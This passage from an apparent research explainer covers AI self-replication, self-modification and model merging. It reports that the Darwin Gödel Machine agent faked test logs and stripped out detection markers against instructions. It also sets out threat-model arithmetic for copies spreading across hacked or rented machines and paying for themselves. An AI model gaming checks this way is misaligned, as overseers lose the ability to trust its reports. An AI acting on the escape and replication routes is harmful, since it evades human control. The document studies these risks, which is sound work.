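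The rating is already somewhat out of date. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they did not assess Palisade's or Anthropic's experiments. In the year after Opus 4 appeared, models went from rarely to usually succeeding on Palisade's target, and an open model completed a chain of copies.

It might not rate them much more highly, though. The most common criticism in the review was that test conditions differed from real ones, and weak targets, known addresses and missing defences are all differences of that kind. Uuk and colleagues concede that for the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to produce highly realistic evidence responsibly. Because their grades describe the quality of the evidence, not probability, an ability that nobody can safely test in the open may stay "speculative" until a program demonstrates it outside a test.

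AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a reason to introduce stronger safeguards, but Air and colleagues report that the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### Making a copy and keeping it alive

The tests of complete replication all ended soon after the copy started to answer, so they did not show how long a copy could last. A copy that lasts an hour does little to help an AI survive or multiply. It would have to last long enough to produce at least one successor.

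Suppose a copy makes *a* attempts to replicate each day, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the copy runs for *L* days before someone removes it. On average it leaves

*R* = *a* × *p* × *L*

successors. If *R* is above 1, the number of copies grows. If *R* is below 1, they die out, however impressive each success may be. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for infections.

Suppose a copy finds one target a day and survives for ten days, the time companies typically need to detect an intruder. At the 6% success rate of Qwen3.5-122B against its third target, *R* would be 0.6 and the chain would end. At the 33% rate of Qwen3.6-27B, *R* would be 3.3 and the copies would multiply quickly. A small difference in reliability could therefore determine whether the copies keep spreading.

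Both inputs are probably too generous. Attacks would succeed much less often against real, defended machines than against Palisade's targets. A copy would also be easier to spot than most intruders, because it would keep busy an expensive chip that somebody else was paying for. The owner of a television box might not notice a copy for months, but the copy would run so slowly that it would take days to do anything. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect the number of infected devices to double every few days at best. At three days per doubling, growth from 15 devices to two million would take about seven weeks, if the supply of vulnerable devices lasted and nobody fixed them.

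An AI could avoid the risk of removal by renting its machines honestly. Renting is fairly cheap for a small model. Qwen3.6-27B needs one chip, which Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,400 a month. The copy would have to earn that much to survive and more to multiply. But competition among copies, as described earlier, could push their earnings down towards the cost of the chip, leaving little money for a second one. Fraud or theft might pay better, but would also attract more attention.

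None of the end-to-end tests required a copy to earn enough to cover its costs or to survive for long while people tried to remove it. RepliBench did include tasks on keeping access to a machine, which was one of the models' weakest areas.

An AI agent could also copy itself without moving the model's weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw owe their character to text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could copy those files to another machine and keep using the same commercial model over the internet. The files are more than two million times smaller than Qwen3.5-122B, so no network monitor would notice their size. This is much easier than copying the weights, but it makes independence much harder, because the company that runs the model would still require payment and could close the account.

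### Where copying comes in the order

Systems well below human level overall have now carried out three of the four parts. They have broken into machines, moved their own weights and started copies that worked, in one case through a chain of three. They needed weak targets and an instruction to begin. If the date *C* requires only that an AI can copy itself without help, human-level AI should be able to do so as soon as it exists, and the interval would begin then.

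No test described here required an AI to get its own weights out of a well-guarded company. The first human-level AI would probably face that obstacle, since it will probably be a large model on a company's own servers, like Claude and GPT. The obstacle may not last long, because the best downloadable models were recently only about four months behind the best closed ones. After a similar delay, an AI of similar ability would not need to steal its weights, because anyone could download them.

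Hardware would then be the main obstacle. K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, so it needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At Air and colleagues' prices, renting these chips would cost $45 to $72 an hour, or more than $30,000 a month. Qwen3.6-27B could not earn that much, but a system that did skilled work all day and night might, at least until many others offered the same work.

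Supporting itself over the long term therefore seems to depend on an AI's general ability much more than copying itself does. An AI can copy files and install software while it is still poor at most jobs, but to support itself it has to earn more than its hardware costs. That could happen a little before human level in some well-paid field, or somewhat after it if competition keeps wages close to the cost of hardware. Neither case obviously requires superhuman ability.

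## Whether AI systems can modify themselves

An exact copy of an AI system is only as capable as the original. To become more capable, the system has to change something, and the difficulty depends on how deep the change goes.

| What the system changes | What it must understand | How it can test the change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its instructions and memory | The task and its own past mistakes | Try the task again, often within minutes | A false note misleads it in every later session |
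| The surrounding program | Ordinary code | Attempt a set of programming problems, over hours | It breaks its own tools, or tampers with the test |
| Its weights | Which training examples have which effects | Train a copy and question it | It loses older skills, or its goals shift |
| The design and training of a successor | AI research | Run small trials, then a full training run | A method that worked in the trials fails at full size, after months of expense |

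AI systems can already improve their performance by changing their memory. In the household-device experiments, small models set up copies more reliably when each generation left notes for the next. But notes only help a model use the abilities it already has.

Alexey Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, points out that a program making deeper changes to itself may crash if it rewrites the lines it is executing. It is safer to edit a copy, start the copy, and keep the original in case the new version fails. Self-modification then depends on copying and leaves two versions running. The older version has to evaluate the newer one, and one of them eventually has to stop. Turchin calls this the "parent and child" problem.

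Some agents change themselves as they work. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which patches its own program while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds itself new tools during a task.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove that a change would help a language model. A new tool for running tests might help one model and hinder another, depending on how each was trained.

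Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with experiment. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffolding. The model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains only the original agent. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
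2. The parent examines the records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best few agents attempt a further 140.
5. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

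The archive of earlier agents is useful because a change may help only after several others have been made. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, at the 4th and 56th rounds. A version that kept only the newest agent did worse, because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test built from real faults in open-source software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It had given itself more precise editing tools and had started to make several attempts at each problem, using a model to choose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent.

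The changes also helped models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they were not just tricks that suited that model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the problems and the best modified agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23% and 33%.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the researchers deliberately started with a very simple agent. It lacked many features that human engineers had already built. The best modified agent roughly matched the leading human-designed open-source agent, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it fell short of the best closed ones.

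Better models have since made a larger difference than this rewriting did. In his spring 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench.

### Cheating on the test

An agent that changes itself to raise a score may raise it without getting better. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine* by Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. The log then became part of the model's input, so later steps treated the code as tested.

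The researchers tried to fix this with self-modification. They inserted special markers into the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was imitating tool use, and the agent lost points. The highest possible score was 2.

One agent reached 1.67 by getting better at detecting and preventing the fakes. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers that the detector relied on from its code, despite instructions to leave them alone. It continued faking, and the detector could no longer catch it.

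The agents could not see the detector's code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this sort of cheating was more common when they could. The researchers caught this case because the archive preserved every change and the system was simple enough for people to read what it had done.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a later system, AIDE², that keeps a change to itself only after a hidden evaluation. Hiding the evaluation makes it harder for the system to tailor changes to it, but somebody has to keep it out of the system's reach. An AI improving itself without human help would have to design a test that its next version could not cheat on.

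### Where later versions levelled off

Several groups have built on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and their systems score higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* gives 56.7% for one successor on 60 SWE-bench problems and 78.3% for another, which used a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. But the systems used different models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from better self-modification.

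Costs have fallen too. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system whose variants share experience instead of keeping each line of descent separate. Each run cost about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot.

Small tests make many of these results imprecise. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), for example, uses harder collections of programming problems but selects only 60 from each to save money. With 60 problems, a score near 50% could be off by about 13 percentage points in either direction.

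The most informative successor is the system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which argues that earlier systems were limited because their tests never changed. The new system also develops its own judge. One group of agents writes code while another learns to review it. At intervals, a new reviewer replaces the current one if it does better on a fixed set of code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer, because the two reviewers judge by different standards.

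The researchers compared this with a similar search that had no evolving reviewer. Both searches used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting to write the code. The table gives the share of problems solved on DeepSWE, a programming test, counting only problems that neither search had used.

| Reasoning effort | Unmodified GPT-6 Astra | Search with fixed tests | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
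|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The search with fixed tests stopped finding better agents partway through its run, while the Red Queen system kept improving. Both still had many unsolved problems, so the first search still had room to improve. A better source of feedback seems to have helped the Red Queen system.

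The advantage was much smaller when the model reasoned for longer. At high effort, the Red Queen agent beat the unmodified model by less than three points, and the agent from the other search did slightly worse than the unmodified model. Some of what the agents had built apparently substituted for longer reasoning. The test was also small. The low-effort scores of 82.1% and 75.0% match 23 and 21 successes out of 28, so the two searches may differ by only two problems.

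An evolving judge can also become too lenient. In an experiment on writing scientific papers, the reviewers tended to favour AI-written work. The researchers therefore collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI work. The process still relied on human decisions, and the agents could not edit the code that ran the search and scoring.

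### A model that writes its own lessons

Unlike these systems, SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), changes its model's weights. People normally choose the examples a model is trained on, but in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to choose its own. They compare the model to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten notes are easier to learn from.

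Suppose the model has to learn the facts in a short passage. It first writes a "self-edit", which in this case is a list of statements that follow from the passage. A training program then fine-tunes the model on the list:

*θ*′ = the result of fine-tuning *θ* on the self-edit

where *θ* stands for the old weights and *θ*′ for the new ones. Fine-tuning works through a small set of added weights, which makes it cheap. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

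A second, outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for the same passage, and the program tries each one separately. It then trains the model to produce more self-edits like the one that led to the best answers. The model doesn't need to understand its own weights, because it learns from the results which kinds of text are useful to train on.

The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training directly on the passages, and 47.0% after training on SEAL's self-edits. SLT Creative's short summary, *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, gives a figure of 46.3% for training on lessons written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. When the model learned from 200 passages together, GPT-4.1's lessons worked slightly better than the self-edits, at 59.4% against 58.2%. A fairly weak model can therefore learn to teach itself about as well as a stronger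 model could teach it, at least for facts in short passages.

The researchers also tried SEAL on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. The self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles, such as by rotating them, and training settings such as the size of each step. The success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it, but each figure comes from only 40 attempts, five on each of eight puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles that they knew the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people.

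Testing a self-edit takes much more computation than producing an ordinary answer, because it means training and questioning a separate version of the model. SLT Creative gives a time of 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, so testing 1,000 of them one after another would take about 8 to 12 hours. The puzzle model had only one billion weights, and the same procedure would take far more computation with a model thousands of times larger.

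### Forgetting

Training a model on something new can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. MIT News reports that SEAL's performance on earlier tasks slowly declines as it keeps adapting, and quotes Zweiger as saying that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off".

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, found a much more severe loss. They had a model with seven billion weights absorb passages in sequence. SEAL scored 1.30% for retaining earlier passages. Their own method scored 20.46%, which is much better but still poor.

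Their method, SCoL, asks the model where to store each lesson. The model names up to ten of its own layers, and the program updates only those. During training, it tries ten such lists for each passage and scores each one by

reward = what the model learned − *λ* × what it forgot

where *λ* sets how much forgetting matters. The model came to choose layers to which its performance was especially sensitive, although nobody had told it which those were. Every update also changes the model that will choose where to put the next lesson, so Wang and colleagues trained it on whole sequences of updates.

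*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to use the older version of a model to preserve its skills in the newer one. The old model generates questions and answers covering what it could already do, and the program mixes these with the new training examples. This reduces forgetting. But even training again on real examples from earlier tasks did not eliminate forgetting, and a good average score could hide the loss of a particular skill.

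*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a method that uses the old model's answers to shrink any part of an update that conflicts with them. In one family of models, the method prevented a larger share of the forgetting in larger models. If that trend continues, forgetting may be less of an obstacle for a human-level AI than for the small models in these experiments.

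A system can test for forgetting if it keeps a list of what it used to do. A change in goals is harder to detect, which is one reason an AI might avoid retraining itself.

### Models that train other models

An AI could also train a successor without changing its own weights. It would need to be good at AI research, and several tests measure parts of that skill.

In PostTrainBench, an AI agent fine-tunes a small model that has had only its main stage of training, with the aim of improving its score on a particular test. Clark reports that the best agents in April 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, produced models that averaged between 25% and 28%. The versions that professional researchers fine-tuned averaged 51%.

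The comparison favors the agents in one respect, because each agent could concentrate on a single test while the professionals were making a model for general use. Newer agents would probably score higher, but in spring 2026 people were still clearly better at this.

AI has done far better at making training code run faster. Anthropic gives its models a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and measures how much they can speed it up. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, Opus 4.5 reached 16.5 times in November, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up.

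AI seems to be furthest ahead where the test is quick and hard to misread, and these two results fit that pattern. An agent can time a program within seconds and immediately try something else, but to fine-tune a model well, it has to choose data, wait for the training to finish and work out why the result was disappointing. The 52-fold figure also applies to only one small program. Training at a large company would not become 52 times as fast, because its engineers have already optimised their code.

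AI agents have also done some research of their own. In another Anthropic experiment that Clark describes, a researcher gave a team of agents a direction to explore in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. The agents found techniques that beat a method designed by Anthropic's researchers, but the experiment was small and the result did not carry over to a production model.

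Clark argues that AI may be able to build its successors without brilliant ideas. Most progress in AI comes from enlarging a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it. In Clark's view, AI could not yet invent radical new ideas in spring 2026, though its later results in mathematics make that less certain. Clark estimates a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. A small demonstration could come within a year or two, but the best models cost much more to train and depend on many people's work.

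Systems well below human level were already rewriting the programs around their models in 2025, so this ability does not delay the date *M*. SEAL changed the weights of small models, but it used a procedure that people had set up. No AI in these tests designed and trained a successor better than itself from beginning to end.

### Whether a modified system gets better at modifying

A rising test score alone does not establish recursive self-improvement, because the system may be getting better at the task without getting better at improving itself.

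Suppose the first round of changes raises performance by *g*, and each later round brings *r* times the gain of the round before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

*g* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *g* were 10 points and *r* were 0.5, the system would gain at most 20 points in total. If *r* were 1, it would keep improving at a steady pace, and above 1 it would accelerate. A test scored out of 100% is a poor way to measure *r*, because any system's gains must shrink as its score nears 100%.

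The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence of recursive self-improvement. In one comparison, the original agent made every modification, so later agents could get better at the task but never made modifications themselves. Progress tapered off quickly. In the full system, modified agents modified themselves, and progress continued for longer. The changes had evidently made the agents better at modifying code as well as at solving test problems.

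This is what one would expect when the task is programming and the agent is itself a program. Even so, the two abilities are not the same. Iacob and colleagues note that an agent's own success rate is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by the results of their whole family:

family score = successes ÷ (successes + failures), counted over the agent and all its descendants

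An agent with a mediocre score of its own can be a good choice if its descendants do well.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) also distinguishes agents that can rewrite the procedure they use to improve themselves from agents that cannot. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent followed a fixed procedure, written by people, to look for its next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that modifies both parts.

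When left to modify themselves, the hyperagents added tools that a human researcher might recognise, including a tracker that compared scores across generations and a memory for ideas about what had worked. In one note, a hyperagent wrote that a recent change had gone too far and the agent was now accepting 94% of the scientific papers it reviewed. It also suggested how to correct this.

The researchers then tested whether the hyperagents had become better at improving. They took the modifying part of an agent that had developed while working on paper reviews and robot training, froze it, and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good grader of Olympiad-level mathematics. The measure was

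improvement = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the median results of five runs:

| What the researchers carried over from earlier work | Improvement after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the part that makes modifications | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine showed almost no improvement in the same test, even though people had adapted the system to the earlier tasks. The hyperagents had therefore learned something about improving agents that was also useful in a new subject. This is the clearest evidence here of a system getting better at modifying itself.

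However, the starting agents scored zero because they did not give their answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. Progress also levelled off. When the researchers let hyperagents that had already worked on the other tasks keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, the median score was 0.64, almost the same as after 50 attempts with the modifying part frozen. Hyperagents that started from nothing reached 0.61 after 200 rounds, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have helped the first group reach roughly the same level sooner. A grader designed by people scored 0.67.

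The researchers say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The model inside each agent, the tasks and the rules for choosing parent agents all stayed the same. Better scaffolding can bring out more of a model's abilities, but the model still limits how well the agent performs.

SEAL changes the model, and its outer loop makes the model better at writing lessons for itself. But people designed the training procedure that produces this improvement, and according to SLT Creative the improvement levelled off after two rounds. Learning the facts in a passage also doesn't obviously help the model write the next lesson. If each update erases earlier ones, later improvements have less to build on.

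To improve itself repeatedly, an AI would have to train a better model and then use that model to do better AI research. The time between human-level and superhuman AI would depend partly on how much of the research at AI companies already works this way.

### Adding up ordinary gains

Weak recursion would not necessarily keep AI near human level. Turchin argues that many separate improvements could add up to a great deal even if none of them made the next one easier. Turchin sorts the possible improvements into these levels:

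- *Hardware*, such as more or faster chips.
- *Learning*, including gathering data and training.
- *Code*, from fixing errors to redesigning the system.
- *Goals*, such as choosing better intermediate aims.
- *Other resources*, such as money or allies.
- *The number of AIs*, by running copies or creating helpers.

Within these levels, Turchin counts about 30 more specific kinds of improvement. Turchin expects each to bring diminishing returns, but thinks gains of different kinds might multiply. If each of the 30 merely doubled the system's effectiveness, the total would be

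2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

Turchin describes a system that started at human level and gained this much as a mild form of superintelligence, and compares it to a billion people. On this argument, the interval between human-level and superhuman AI could end without an intelligence explosion.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If each improvement added 20% instead of 100%, the result would be 1.2³⁰, or about 240. If only ten of the improvements were independent, ten doublings would give 1,024. It is also unclear what a billionfold gain in intelligence would mean. Turchin acknowledges that intelligence has no linear scale and describes the estimates for each level as guesses.

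The argument depends most on the claim that gains from different improvements multiply. Turchin's evidence comes from computer chess, where adding processors eventually stops helping, but the benefits of more processors and faster ones multiply. Experiments on self-modifying agents give mixed evidence. In one that supports the claim, the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolding added 30 points with the model used during the search and about 40 with a newer one, so better code and a better model reinforced each other.

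In the Red Queen experiment, the new scaffolding eliminated 43% of the model's failures at low reasoning effort but only 16% at high effort, because longer reasoning had already fixed many of the problems that the scaffolding would have fixed.

Small improvements are also hard to verify. If one chess program is 1% stronger than another, it might win 5,050 games out of 10,000, but chance alone often produces a lead of that size. Ignoring draws, it would take around 40,000 games to be reasonably sure which program is stronger. Similarly, it would take about 20,000 attempts by each of two coding agents to distinguish one that solves 51% of problems from one that solves 50%, but some of these experiments used only 60 problems. A system that tests itself on 60 problems will often discard small improvements and keep changes that scored well by chance.

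Thousands of copies could make these attempts at the same time, as in the experiments Shulman imagined, but someone would have to pay for every test.

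## Whether separate AI systems can be merged

When one copy among thousands learns something useful, the others could all switch to its weights, but they would then lose whatever they had learned separately. Merging is a way to keep both. Weights and learning are easier to merge than goals.

### Adding up changes to the weights

Suppose developers train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on programming. Each specialist's weights are then the original weights plus a set of changes, and someone can add both sets of changes to the original:

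*θ*(merged) = *θ*₀ + *λ*₁(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀) + *λ*₂(*θ*₂ − *θ*₀)

Here *θ*₀ stands for the original weights, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ for those of the specialists, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ for how much of each specialist's changes to keep. More specialists simply add more terms. This is what happens to an invented model with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
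| Mathematics specialist | 2.3 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Programming specialist | 2.0 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Merged model (both *λ* = 1) | 2.3 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

The merged model keeps the mathematics specialist's change to weight 1 and the programming specialist's change to weight 2. The changes to weight 3 cancel out, so the merged model loses some of what each specialist learned. Whether a real merger works depends largely on how much the specialists' changes conflict in this way.

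### Why a common ancestor matters

The same arithmetic usually ruins models that developers trained separately from scratch. A very small network shows why. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, passes them through two internal units, and outputs the difference between them. Two networks can do this with their units in opposite orders:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | *x* | *y* | unit 1 − unit 2 = *x* − *y* |
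| Network B | *y* | *x* | unit 2 − unit 1 = *x* − *y* |
| Average of A and B | (*x* + *y*)/2 | (*x* + *y*)/2 | 0 |

Two networks can give the same answer to every question, yet averaging their weights can produce a network that always answers zero. This can happen when the same units are in a different order in each network. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that the order of the units in a separately trained network is arbitrary. Even a layer with ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders. Models fine-tuned from a common ancestor inherit its order, so each weight still does roughly the same thing in all of them.

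They also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much worse an average can be than the two models that went into it:

error of the average − average of the two errors ≤ (*c*/8) × (distance between the models)²

where *c* measures how sharply the error can curve as the weights change. If two models are ten times closer together, the possible damage is a hundred times smaller. Reinforcement learning in particular may barely move the weights. In one pair of specialists, the typical change was about the smallest step that the usual 16-bit number format can record.

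Closeness may not be the whole explanation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, 2023) attributes successful merging to a property that models acquire in pre-training, in which different directions of change affect different kinds of input. A change that helps a model with satellite photographs, for example, would then have little effect on how well it reads street signs.

Researchers can try to match up the units of unrelated models before averaging them. But *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026) notes that these methods still require the models to have the same architecture, and that most demonstrations used models with fewer than a billion weights.

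### From model soups to large language models

Weight merging became popular in 2022 with "model soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. The greedy version adds a model to the average only if it improves results on a set of test examples reserved for this check. Song and Zheng report that greedy soups recognised images better than any of the models they combined, and took no more computation to run than a single model.

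Later that year, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of adding up changes. The researchers fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, such as recognising cars and reading house numbers. Merging two of these models kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. The changes for different tasks were nearly at right angles, which may be why they interfered so little.

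Researchers have also trained a copy of a small language model to write toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting changes in its weights from the original model. The share of the original model's outputs that were toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little effect on its general command of language.

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, combined up to eight specialist models of 1 billion to 64 billion weights each. Larger models merged better, and so did specialists built from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. When the specialists came from an 8-billion-weight model with only basic training, merging eight instead of two cut the merged model's score from 66% of the specialists' own to 39%. When they came from the instruction-following version, the score fell only from 91% to 86%.

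The merged models often did worse than the specialists on the specialists' own tasks. But on unfamiliar tasks, models merged from more than six large specialists did better than a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks together.

Each model added to a merge tends to bring a smaller gain. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that merging five specialists provides about 85% of the available gain, and merging six about 90%. If this holds for larger groups, an AI with a thousand specialised copies would gain little from merging the weights of all of them instead of a well-chosen few.

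The models also have to be worth combining. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four language models, using twelve fine-tuned versions of each that other people had put online. The versions had overlapping or conflicting purposes. Only simply adding together the changes made by fine-tuning reliably produced a better model, and the average improvement was generally below 1%. This is probably a better guide to what happens when an AI merges with whatever related models it can find than experiments in which researchers train specialist models for merging.

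### Searching for a recipe

People used to choose the models and the values of *λ* largely by intuition. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) automated much of this in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, using an evolutionary search that tries many recipes, keeps the better ones and varies them. The search could choose a different mixture for each layer. They used it to combine a Japanese language model with models trained on mathematics. The merged model had 7 billion weights and beat some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion on standard tests.

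The search could also leave the layers unchanged and send text through some layers of one model and then some of another. This avoids matching individual weights, so in principle it could join models from different families. But with 64 layers to choose from and 60 steps, each of which can also be left empty, there are 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸. Akiba and colleagues had to restrict the search heavily to make it practical.

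Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, mixed models of different sizes. They added weights that had no effect to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model until it had the same shape as a 32-billion-weight one, then averaged the two. The original models scored 70.4% and 74.2% across 16 tests, and the best mixture scored 75.3%. But the mixtures they tested took at least 96% of their weights from one of the two models, which is much less than a full merger, and mixing in nearly equal parts often destroyed the result.

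### Weight merging in 2026

Some developers now merge weights when building large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes a model with about 375 billion weights. The developers trained five specialist models from the same starting point, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Different teams could train them on different clusters. Merging the weights took a few minutes and kept most of each specialist's gains.

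Tests of the merged model revealed gaps, such as difficulty with unfamiliar agent software, and the developers spent more than eight days on further training. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model that a smaller company made by merging three specialist models. It reports that a short round of training after the merger brought no net improvement.

A more careful merger can account for how each specialist uses its weights. In *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist each answer 256 problems in its own field. They recorded the inputs to each layer while the specialists processed their own good answers. For each layer, they calculated the merged weights that would best reproduce each specialist's output on its usual inputs.

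| | Average of seven tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 10.0% | 45.7% |
| Mathematics specialist | 59.8% | 43.3% | 71.3% |
| Programming specialist | 53.6% | 30.0% | 86.0% |
| Merged model | 61.1% | 38.3% | 84.1% |

The merged model has the best average because it is good at both subjects, though it scores slightly below the relevant specialist on each of the two tests shown. The choice of answers mattered more than the calculation. Some of the mathematics specialist's answers repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and when Yang and colleagues left these in, the merged model did no better on AIME 2025 than one made by simple addition.

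There is little sign yet that a merged model can make discoveries that neither of the original models could. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) compares weight merging with distillation and with training on all subjects at once. All three made the model more likely to find the right answer at the first attempt, but none measurably widened the range of problems it could solve given many attempts. So far, these methods have mostly combined existing abilities in one model, which is useful but would not lift a group of human-level systems far above human level.

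Developers can also keep the specialists as separate parts of one model instead of blending them. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) describes a way to do this with separately trained parts and a router, a small trained component that selects which parts process each piece of text. This reduces interference, but each added specialist makes the model larger.

### Pooling experience through shared updates

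Copies can combine what they have learned after every training step. Suppose three copies with identical weights each work on a different example, and the changes they compute for a certain weight are +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01. If all three apply the average, +0.01, they remain identical, and each has learned from all three examples. The result is the same as if one model had seen all the examples in a single step.

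Geoffrey Hinton bases his argument about "hive minds" on the fact that digital computers can run exactly the same weights on many machines, so a change learned by one copy can be used by every other copy. The strengths of the connections in one person's brain suit that person's particular neurons, and would be useless in another's even if someone could read them out. People therefore have to teach one another through words and examples, which is very slow. Hinton concludes that many copies of a digital mind can acquire far more experience than any person could in a lifetime.

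Developers already train models this way. K2-Horizon's developers used reinforcement learning in which many copies of the model attempted tasks while a separate program, the trainer, updated the weights. For the search specialist, each batch contained 64 tasks with 32 attempts at each, or 2,048 attempts. The trainer compared each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same task and made the choices in the better attempts more likely. It then sent the new weights to every copy.

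On long tasks, a copy keeps working while the trainer updates the weights. If new weights arrive partway through a job, the copy finishes the job with them. The trainer discards an attempt if any part of it came from weights more than five updates old. This training setup is the closest existing thing to the central AI in Patel's automated firm, which learns from all its copies.

Much of the copies' experience is lost in training. If all 32 attempts at a task get the same score, they provide no training signal, so the trainer discards them. The other attempts change the model's tendencies only slightly. A copy's hours of work on a spreadsheet may make every copy a little better at spreadsheets, but the others won't remember what that spreadsheet contained.

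The method also needs fast connections. The full K2-Horizon model takes up 758 gigabytes. Sending it to another machine takes about 10 minutes at ten gigabits a second, and about 17 hours at 100 megabits a second, a speed more typical of a home. Compression would help, but learning as one would still be much harder for copies scattered across hacked or rented computers than for copies in a data centre.

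This happens only during training, so the thousands of copies now answering people's questions don't learn from one another unless the developer later trains the model on records of their work.

### Teaching, notes and internal states

Systems that cannot share updates can still teach one another. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates the teacher's answers. Several developers now use a version in which the student writes the answers itself and a specialist teacher scores each word by how likely the teacher would have been to write it, which corrects the student's own mistakes.

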